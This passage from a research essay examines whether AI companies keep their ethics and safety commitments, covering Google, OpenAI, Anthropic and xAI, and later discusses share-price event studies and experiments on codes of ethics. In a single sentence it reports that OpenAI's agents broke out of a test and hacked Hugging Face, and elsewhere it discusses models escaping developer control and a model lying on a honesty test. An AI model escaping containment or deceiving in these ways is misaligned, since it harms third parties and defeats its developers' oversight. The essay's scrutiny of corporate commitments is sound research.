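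A better test came that October, when Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google told Bloomberg that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. Google may have given up a chance at a valuable contract because of its principles, or it may have used them as a dignified reason to leave a contest it expected to lose.

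Google had called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

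Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and that it was willing to adapt its approach. In a later edition of its *AI Principles*, it added that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with three broad tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. It removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance, but still promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post that began with its annual progress report and safety framework. The company cited global competition for leadership in AI and its belief that democracies should lead. The post did not mention weapons or surveillance, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to discover what Google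 had removed.

Military work followed in July 2025, when the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the military use its Gemini models for classified work. The agreement covered lawful military purposes but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a report by Japan's Kyodo News summarised in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). The Pentagon then named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director resigned over the contracts.

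Google removed the pledge, but it is less clear that the new work would have broken it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and Google could argue that the model's main purpose is not to injure anyone. The protection against surveillance has more clearly narrowed. In 2018 Google ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, whoever the target was, while the reported 2026 exclusion protects only Americans.

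The dated texts also help with a dispute inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who campaigned against the agreement from within, recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". They have changed since 2018, though his claim may be true of the 2025 version.

### OpenAI's computing pledge and its delayed model

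In July 2023, in a post called *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, over four years. The team would work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, known as alignment. Computing power is scarce at every AI company, so the chips the team used could not be used to train or run products. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That month, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had struggled to get computing power.

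As worded, the promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's capacity later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total. The wording also lets OpenAI argue that it has not broken the promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and the company could still give the computing power to other alignment researchers. That defence looks weak for a promise made to a team that lasted less than a year. However, the main evidence comes from former insiders, and outsiders cannot check it without records of who used the chips.

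OpenAI has also slowed its work for safety reasons. In August 2026, the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the Critical threshold in the company's safety framework. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the release was initially limited to businesses.

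This is how an if-then commitment should work, with the company adding safeguards before release once the dangerous ability appeared. It is hard to judge how much the slowdown set OpenAI back, since it was announced less than four weeks before the launch and nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released the model. A pause earlier that summer more clearly set the company back. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stopped much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. But a company has reasons to stop after a serious security failure whether or not it has promised to.

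OpenAI had been less strict in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from The Midas Project, which tracks such policies, Gallagher writes that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, one of them the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. A company that interprets its own rules can thus avoid the burden of a commitment without openly breaking it or changing its wording.

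### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because the company has published each version with a list of changes. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for a model, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It called the main requirements "difficult, binding constraints".

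| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals' conduct counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities | Rivals' dangerous models were no excuse, though it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If it lacked the required security for a model at least as capable as one already over the threshold | It might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
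| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals had strong safety measures and it did not match them | The main commitments to delay depended on rivals |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

One of these promises became costly, and Anthropic largely kept it. In May 2025 it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections, mainly against misuse of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, although it was not certain that the models had crossed the threshold requiring these protections. It built classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* estimated that the required level of security would take 5–10% of the company's employees.

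Anthropic had also loosened the requirements shortly beforehand. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define its tests for the next danger level before developing models at the current one. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said the relevant dangers came mostly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from an employee stealing it. That may be correct, but the timing is what one would expect if a company were weakening a promise as it became harder to keep.

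Anthropic's promise to pause was never tested. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company warned that careful developers could stop while careless ones pressed ahead, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It moved its more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to resist government hackers, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It did not lower its existing protections. Because Anthropic withdrew the promise when it expected keeping it to become very costly, outsiders do not know whether it would have paused.

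### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment at a large cost. The Pentagon had demanded permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also drive away other defence contractors. The dispute was still costing Anthropic business months later. On 3 September, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, one of the company's most advanced models, according to Semafor.

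This is one of the clearest sacrifices in the field, because the government had stated the consequences of refusing and Anthropic could have avoided them by changing its terms. But public attention also raised the penalty for giving in, since yielding to an ultimatum in front of its staff and customers would have damaged much of the reputation for caution on which Anthropic had built its business. Even here, *v* and *p* are hard to separate.

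The commitment Anthropic defended was also narrower than an earlier one. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic among the companies that once banned military applications and reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Such a link would not break a promise about mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, since militaries use AI in many other ways.

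That February, Anthropic gave up one promise before keeping it had hurt the company, and kept another that already had. This makes it hard to classify the company as sincere or insincere, and a researcher can draw a firmer conclusion about each commitment than about the company.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their safeguards to what competitors do. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the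 wider retreat from pause pledges, some of it tied to competitors in this way, as a "moving goalpost".

A clause that lets a company drop a safeguard unless every rival adopts it weakens a promise more than it may seem to, because a single careless rival can release everyone else. Suppose a company has five rivals and each has an 80% chance of adopting the safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that all five adopt it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the companies also react to one another's choices, one defection can lead to more.

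Under its older policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did worse. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do well or if it has a clear lead, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. If several careful companies each wait for proof that the others are careful, they may all keep the weaker safeguards. Neither condition covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind, so the company has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause in that case.

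Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether such a promise applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold and will have to use its judgement. Journalists and researchers know even less about how close its rivals are and how well they protect their models.

### Is revision a form of washing?

Companies defend their revisions partly by saying that they have learned more. Google (2026) described its new principles as reflecting its "latest understanding" of the opportunities and risks. Anthropic (2026) gave more evidence. It had expected tests to show when a model crossed a danger threshold, but once its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, and the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, but found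 that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

A strict promise can also distort the measurements it depends on, because a company has a strong reason not to find danger if finding it would stop its business. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

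If companies revise their promises because they are learning, some revisions should make those promises stricter. Anthropic's revisions have included both stricter and looser terms. When it dropped its commitment to pause, it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request outside reviews of those reports and approve the reviewers. In July it cut the group entitled to read the reports in full from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, according to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Google's 2025 revision of its principles looks less like learning, because the company did not explain what it had learned about weapons or surveillance.

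The other defence is that restraint by one company achieves nothing. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that its own contribution to the risk would be small if a rival had already created a serious danger. Whether that is right depends on the danger. A terrorist who can get help with a weapon from one careless company's model gains little from a second. But if the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, every poorly guarded model adds a chance of disaster. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing one, a second model almost doubles the total risk, to 1.99%.

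In 2026 Anthropic relied more on a different argument, that if a careful company stops, it will lose its ability to do safety research and influence others, and the least careful companies will set the pace. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real, and argue that admitting these limits is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They had thought a pause unlikely even before the revision. But they also note that Anthropic gave up a way to warn governments, which would have found a company that stopped work at great expense far more convincing than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on.

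Anthropic had already considered a version of the argument about rivals in 2023 and rejected it, writing that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It now says that it had hoped governments would coordinate the hardest safeguards by the time they were needed, and that politics has since shifted towards competition. Circumstances did change, but the 2023 policy did not make the pause conditional on government help, and people relied on the policy as written. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change "massive" and recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies.

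Critics reply that a promise does not constrain a company that can revise it whenever it likes. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who fund enormous training runs will not accept limits on their returns. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after the 2026 revision, some observers concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

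Taken literally, the critics' claim is true only if *m* is zero. It was above zero for Anthropic, which needed its board's approval, had to publish the new text, and attracted hostile headlines. Anthropic also says the old policy led it to build expensive safeguards in 2025. Yet *m* was evidently too small to protect the promise that mattered most, and the law has done little to raise it. Gallagher writes that just before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. The company can therefore revise its voluntary promises without breaking the framework that the law enforces.

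A company can revise a promise without ethics-washing. The charge is stronger if the company gained a good reputation from the promise while it was easy to keep, withdrew it as keeping it became harder, and gave a reason it had already known when it made the promise. Plainly announcing what is being removed and replacing it with something checkable weakens the charge. Anthropic's revision has some features that strengthen the charge and some that weaken it. Google was less open about its 2025 revision, although it had warned from the start that its approach might change.

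### Promises kept without publicity

All these cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word. Journalists report retreats and dramatic sacrifices, but they rarely cover routine compliance, such as an engineer delaying a minor release by three days to finish a required test.

Selective reporting can greatly distort how often companies appear to break their promises. Suppose companies kept 90 of 100 promises that became costly and broke the other 10. If the press reported 8 of the breaches and only 9 of the promises kept, a reader of those 17 stories would conclude that companies break their word almost half the time. Reporting can also make companies look more reliable than they are, since they hide breaches and publicise their sacrifices. For example, OpenAI gave the news of Astra's slower release to Axios first.

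A full register of commitments would start from the promises instead of the news. It would record each promise's exact wording, date, conditions and later changes, and it would include untested promises. Parts of such a register exist. Anthropic lists every version of its policy, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps an unofficial copy of Google's earlier principles. An outside copy is safer because a company can rewrite or delete its own page. The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks changes and apparent violations at the major AI companies, but a list of violations does not show how many promises the companies kept.

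The register would also need a rule for disputed cases. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, Gallagher reports. One researcher might record this as a broken promise and another as a narrow reading of the promise. Researchers should settle such rules before looking at the cases, and two people should classify each case separately.

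Evidence of what companies decided would be the hardest to collect. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Without the text of Google's agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether its exclusions bind the military or only record what the parties intend. Quiet compliance is even harder to see because the evidence is in test logs and internal messages.

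Inspectors inside AI companies could see some of the evidence on whether commitments hold. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether they keep their safety commitments, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without agreed standards, a way to report failures to people outside the company, and rules that oblige companies to fix those failures. To supply a register of kept and broken promises, inspectors would have to record both with equal care and be free to publish them.

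## What can share prices reveal about a commitment?

Investors react to news about a company within minutes and lose money if they misjudge it, so several researchers have used share prices to assess ethical commitments. They usually run an event study, which tests whether a share price moved unusually around the date of the news.

### How an event study works

A share may rise on the day of an announcement only because the whole market rose. To remove the market's influence, researchers first estimate how the share normally moves with it. In the standard version, as McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, describe it, they take daily returns from a period before the news, often from 250 to 50 trading days before, and fit the line

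expected return = *a* + *b* × market return.

Here *a* is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and *b* is how strongly the share follows the market. Then

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window, the days on which researchers expect the news to affect the price.

Suppose a company publishes AI principles on a Monday, and that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2.

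| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1.0% | +1.2% | +2.0% | +0.8% |
| Tuesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.3% | +0.3% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 1.1%, or $550 million for a company worth $50 billion. But share prices also move for no visible reason. If the abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or 2.8%, so a movement of 1.1% is unremarkable. Researchers therefore average over many companies, whose random movements partly cancel out.

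Without the adjustment for the market, a fall in a company's shares can be wrongly attributed to news about the company. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that Amazon's shares fell 8% on 10 and 11 October 2018, when the press reported that the company had scrapped a sexist recruiting algorithm, and suggests a link. But the American market fell about 5% on those two days. If Amazon's *b* was 1.5, its shares would have been expected to fall about 8% even without the news.

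The adjustment removes only the market's movement, so any other news about the company in the window still looks like an effect of the announcement. On 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its AI principles, its parent company Alphabet also reported quarterly results that disappointed investors. The shares fell about 7% the next day, and an event study could not show how much of that fall, if any, was due to the change in the principles.

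McWilliams and Siegel re-analysed three studies of corporate responsibility, excluding companies whose share prices could have been affected by other important news. One study had found that companies lost about 5.5% of their value over the 41 trading days around their withdrawal from apartheid South Africa. All 39 companies had other important news in that period, which left none to analyse. Over 11 days, 19 companies had no such news. They lost 1.0% on average, compared with 2.4% for all 39, and their loss was too small to distinguish from chance. The other two studies, on awards for affirmative action and on findings of discrimination, also showed no significant effect after the same check. Small samples make real effects harder to detect, and McWilliams and Siegel did not conclude that responsible decisions leave prices unchanged. They recommended a window of one or two days unless researchers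 can justify a longer one.

### One price, several explanations

A well-run event study can show whether investors changed their minds about a company's future profits or the risk of owning its shares. It can't show whether the company meant its promise. It also can't show whether the company kept the promise, because on the day of the announcement the company has not had time to keep or break it.

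Let *B* be the profit that investors expect the company to gain from a better reputation, *k* the cost of keeping the promise, and *q* the probability they give to the company keeping it. Ignoring risk, the company's value changes by

*B* − *qk*.

The event study measures only the result, and many combinations of the three quantities produce the same result. In the table, keeping the promise would cost $400 million.

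| Change in value | A sincere company | A company that is ethics-washing |
|---|---|---|
| Up $60 million | Reputation worth $460 million; investors are sure it will keep its promise | Reputation worth $100 million; investors see a 10% chance that it will |
| None | Reputation worth $400 million; investors are sure | Reputation worth $100 million; investors see a 25% chance |
| Down $60 million | Reputation worth $340 million; investors are sure | Reputation worth $100 million; investors see a 40% chance |

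The price can also fail to move because investors expected the announcement, or because the promise is too small to matter to a large company. If a researcher somehow knew *B* and *k*, they could calculate *q* from the price, but *q* is only what investors believed, and investors have little more access to the company's test logs than anyone else.

Share prices could still help assess one part of a charge of ethics-washing, that the commitment benefits the company's reputation. A reliable rise would suggest that investors expected some benefit, but it would not show that society gained. McWilliams and Siegel point out that shareholders can profit from a responsible decision whose costs fall on customers or workers, so they recommend measuring the effects on those groups directly.

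### The Business Roundtable statement

The best-studied pledge is the Business Roundtable's statement of 19 August 2019, which promised to serve workers, customers and others as well as shareholders. In *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation*, Glambosky, Jory and Ngo compared 163 listed signatories with 3,436 companies that had not signed. Over the day of the statement and the trading day before it, the signatories had an average abnormal return of +0.24%, against −0.16% for the others. When they matched companies on size, profitability and other characteristics, the difference was between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points.

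Glambosky and colleagues concluded that investors welcomed the pledge and that putting all these groups first had "unlocked value", but their figures are less clear. In the most detailed of their three models of expected returns, which allows for company size and recent performance, the signatories gained only 0.06%. Four-fifths of the difference between signatories and non-signatories came from a fall among the non-signatories. The researchers also calculated results for several time windows but reported only one.

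The estimated gain for the median signatory, $4.4 million to $7.3 million, is too low because it is based on the median value of all the companies in the sample, about $1.8 billion. A typical signatory was worth around $33 billion, so the same percentage gains would come to roughly $80 million to $130 million.

A more basic problem is that all the signatories share one date. The usual test treats each company's result as independent, but the share prices of similar companies move together for reasons that overall market movements don't explain. If investors happened to favour large, established companies on those two days, most signatories would have gained whether or not they had signed.

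A small correlation between companies is enough to undermine the result. If *n* companies have abnormal returns with standard deviation *σ* and an average correlation of *r* with one another, the standard error of their average is

(*σ* ÷ √*n*) × √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 163 companies and a correlation of only 0.02, the second factor is √4.24, or about 2.1. The true standard error is then about twice the usual test's estimate, and the 163 companies provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Glambosky and colleagues' main comparison had a *t*-statistic of 3.1, above the usual significance threshold of about 2. If the signatories had this correlation beyond anything they shared with the comparison group, the statistic would drop to about 1.5. Adding more signatories would help little, because the standard error cannot fall below *σ*√*r*.

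Matching companies on size and industry reduces the problem but may not remove it. A better check would be to calculate the same difference between signatories and non-signatories for every two-day period in the previous year. If gaps of 0.4 points were common when there was no pledge, the one in August 2019 would be weak evidence that the pledge affected share prices.

Research on hacking and data breaches shows that such corrections can change a study's conclusion. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, which covers 2012 to 2022, adjusted for correlation between companies and for the extra volatility that news brings. Unlike earlier work, it found no statistically significant effect on prices across the market.

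In a second study of the Roundtable statement, *Market reactions to the Business Roundtable August 19, 2019 announcement*, Janney and Chaudhuri (2024) examined whether investors believed the pledge would make companies perform better or dismissed it as what managers thought investors wanted to hear. The two-day market reaction across 140 companies was positive, in line with the first study, but it was negative for companies that had made similar announcements before.

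Investors may have found the repetition tiresome or suspicious. Or it may have persuaded them that the companies would spend money on workers and suppliers, while adding little to the reputation the companies had gained from their earlier announcements. In the terms used above, *B* would have been close to zero and *q* would have gone up, so the companies' value would have fallen *because* investors believed the promise. The companies with earlier announcements may also have been concentrated in industries whose shares did badly over those two days.

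Janney and Chaudhuri's result doesn't independently confirm the first study either. Only 181 executives signed, so the two samples must overlap heavily, and both studies cover the same few days of trading.

Glambosky and colleagues also found that over the following four quarters, signatories cut their share buybacks, which return money to shareholders, by about half a percentage point more than non-signatories did. That would fit a company that had begun to put other groups first. However, signatories had been buying back about three times as much relative to their size, so they had more to cut. The four quarters also include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many large companies suspended buybacks. The study does not show that employees or communities received the money. Signatories also had worse records of legal violations than their industry peers, so a rise in their share prices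 can hardly have been a reward for good conduct.

### Thirty-one data protection fines

Researchers can also look at how investors react when a company is caught misbehaving. If investors expect unethical conduct to cost the company nothing beyond the fine, it has little financial reason to keep its principles. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, studied 31 fines that regulators imposed on listed companies from 2020 to 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. They describe the fines as punishment for AI ethics violations.

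For each fine, Méndez-Suárez and colleagues estimated how the company's shares normally moved with the market, then added up the shares' abnormal returns from five trading days before the decision to five days after it. Only 3 of the 31 totals were statistically significant, those for Google (−8.9%), the credit-reporting company Equifax (−10.8%) and Amazon (−13.4%). The fines totalled €1.83 billion. They concluded that markets do not react to AI misconduct and that companies consider fines worth paying.

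The sample consists of privacy violations, some of which may have involved AI, so the label "AI" does not fit it as a whole. The study included fines of at least €450,000 against companies with listed shares, whether or not AI was involved. Regulators fined British Airways after hackers stole customers' details, H&M for keeping records of employees' private lives, and the Italian telephone company TIM over unwanted marketing calls. Amazon's €746 million fine, over targeted advertising, has a closer connection to AI, since companies commonly use machine learning to decide who sees an advertisement. The study does not record whether the companies had made any commitment about AI.

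The conclusion that markets don't react is also too strong, because the study would have missed most effects of a realistic size. Suppose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day.

- Over 11 days, the standard deviation of one company's total is 2% × √11 = 6.6%.
- A single company's shares would therefore have to move by about 13% (1.96 × 6.6%) to count as significant.
- For the average of 31 independent cases, the standard error is 6.6% ÷ √31 = 1.2%, and the threshold is about 2.3%.

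A study of this size would therefore usually miss an average effect smaller than 2.3%. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues note that earlier research on corporate misconduct typically found losses of 1–2%. If the true loss were 1.5%, the study would detect it only about one time in four.

Testing the companies one at a time made detection harder still. The average of the 31 totals is −2.1%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of more than 4%. The three significant cases are weak evidence of an effect, since chance alone would produce three or more about a fifth of the time.

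Even these calculations are generous, because the 31 cases are not independent. Meta appears four times. The study counts two fines against the French retailer Carrefour separately, although they fell on the same day and so have the same share price movement. Three of the fines against telephone companies in Spain also share a date.

Some of the results also appear to have the wrong sign. The study dates Amazon's €746 million fine to 11 February 2022, although Amazon had disclosed it in July 2021. Amazon's shares jumped 13.5% at the start of the window around the later date, after strong quarterly results, and kept most of that gain. A large positive return would therefore make sense, but the study reports −13.4%. Equifax's shares rose by almost 15% in one day during its window, also after good results, yet the study reports a loss of 10.8%. If the signs are reversed throughout, the average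 is a rise of 2.1%, and the study's other findings, that investors punished fines on subsidiaries more and fines on repeat offenders less, are reversed too.

Even with perfect data, there would be innocent explanations for a share price that didn't react to a fine. One of the fines on Google was for €600,000, far too little to affect the value of a company worth around $1 trillion. Investors also knew about some of the penalties long before they were imposed. The British regulator had announced in 2019 that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million, so the final figure of £20 million, in October 2020, was good news for shareholders.

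### Investors and AI commitments

There appears to be no published event study of AI principles, ethics boards or safety pledges, and none of the studies discussed here tests the withdrawal of one. Wen and Guo studied market reactions to AI washing in China, but their work concerns claims about capability. The nearest substitute is Ceccarelli and Wang's (2026) study of how investors price the social risks of AI. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* sorts American companies outside the technology industry by their existing ESG ratings and examines them around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

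Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest ratings gained about 1.0%. The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies more exposed to AI. It came mainly from the social part of the ratings, particularly scores for privacy and data security. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts differently for the two groups, but the price of insurance against a crash rose more for companies with weak social ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that ChatGPT made investors more worried about rare disasters, such as a large data leak, at companies that manage such risks badly.

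Like the Roundtable studies, this study depends heavily on a single date. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the US Federal Reserve also signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the American market jumped about 3%. Companies with high and low ratings may respond differently to interest rates. Ceccarelli and Wang partly address this by finding the same pattern a year later, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. But neither event involved a new promise by the companies in the study. The ratings may also partly reflect how much companies write about their values, as Baker and colleagues found for diversity, so the result can't show that investors distinguish talk from conduct.

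Statistical results are more reliable when the announcements studied fall on different dates, because one unusual day cannot affect them all. Keil, Martin and Schiereck's *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* examined 526 announcements about AI by large European companies from 2015 to 2024 and found an average abnormal return of −0.18% over three days. Mentioning rules such as the EU's AI Act made no significant difference. This result gives little reason to expect a large reaction to statements about responsible AI, although complying with a law is different from making a voluntary commitment.

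Researchers have also measured how share prices react to AI incidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21% at five American firms. With so few firms, one large loss can dominate the average. For example, the average would also be 21% if one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each.

Event studies have often been impossible for the companies whose commitments matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral had no listed shares when they made most of their commitments. Private investors usually value such companies only when the companies raise money, and months of other news separate one valuation from the next. The shares of a listed investor are a poor substitute. If a stake in an AI developer makes up 3% of the investor's value, a 5% fall in the developer's value would lower the investor's share price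 by only 0.15%.

The White House commitments of July 2023 show that an event study can miss all but large effects, even among listed companies. Of the seven original signatories, only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had listed shares. If the four companies' share prices moved independently, each with a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, their average move over a two-day window would have to be about 2.1% to be statistically significant. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $31 billion, far more than a pledge to test models and report on them is likely to cost or earn. In practice, these companies' shares tend to move together, which raises the threshold.

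Share prices may also influence what companies do. Cao, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies*, found that companies hired more AI staff after investors reacted well to their AI plans. If managers treat ethical commitments the same way, a fall in the share price after a costly pledge could lead them to weaken it, even if they made it sincerely.

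## Do principles and ethics teams change decisions inside companies?

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to do. Studying the people who build its products is a more direct way to find out whether principles or ethics staff have changed anyone's decisions. Most of this research consists of interviews, with only a few experiments.

### Does reading a code of ethics change a developer's choice?

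The closest thing to a direct test is *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), a study of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

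Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short stories that each ended in a choice between two actions, and either chose an action or said they were unsure. Most of the vignettes came from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum, about things such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

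McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between participants who saw a code of ethics and those who did not, among either students or professionals. On the Volkswagen vignette, their published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites this experiment as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero". The experiment was too small to show that. Suppose 40% of professionals would choose a certain action without the code. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

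√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.096,

so the groups would have to differ by about 19 percentage points (1.96 × 0.096) to reach significance. The correction for testing 11 vignettes at once raises that bar further. A code that changed one decision in ten would usually have gone unnoticed.

The comparison was also narrow. Both groups were told that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the text of a code adds anything to that assurance. It measured what people said they would do when no manager was pressing them to deliver a product. Participants read the code only once, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company trains its staff in a code, promotes people for following it, or lets a reviewer stop a launch. Those measures could increase a code's effect, while a deadline could reduce it.

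McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, which used business students. No replication of the ACM experiment appears to have been published.

One of the study's minor results may be more useful to companies than the main one. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have, according to the published counts. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a memorable case could influence people more than a general rule.

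### Reminders, advice and better data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built instead of what they said they would do. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found in a job application. They applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. Each engineer received one of four starting points at random:

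- data from an unrepresentative sample of people
- data without that problem
- the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the unrepresentative data, the reminder, and a jargon-free guide to correcting for the sample

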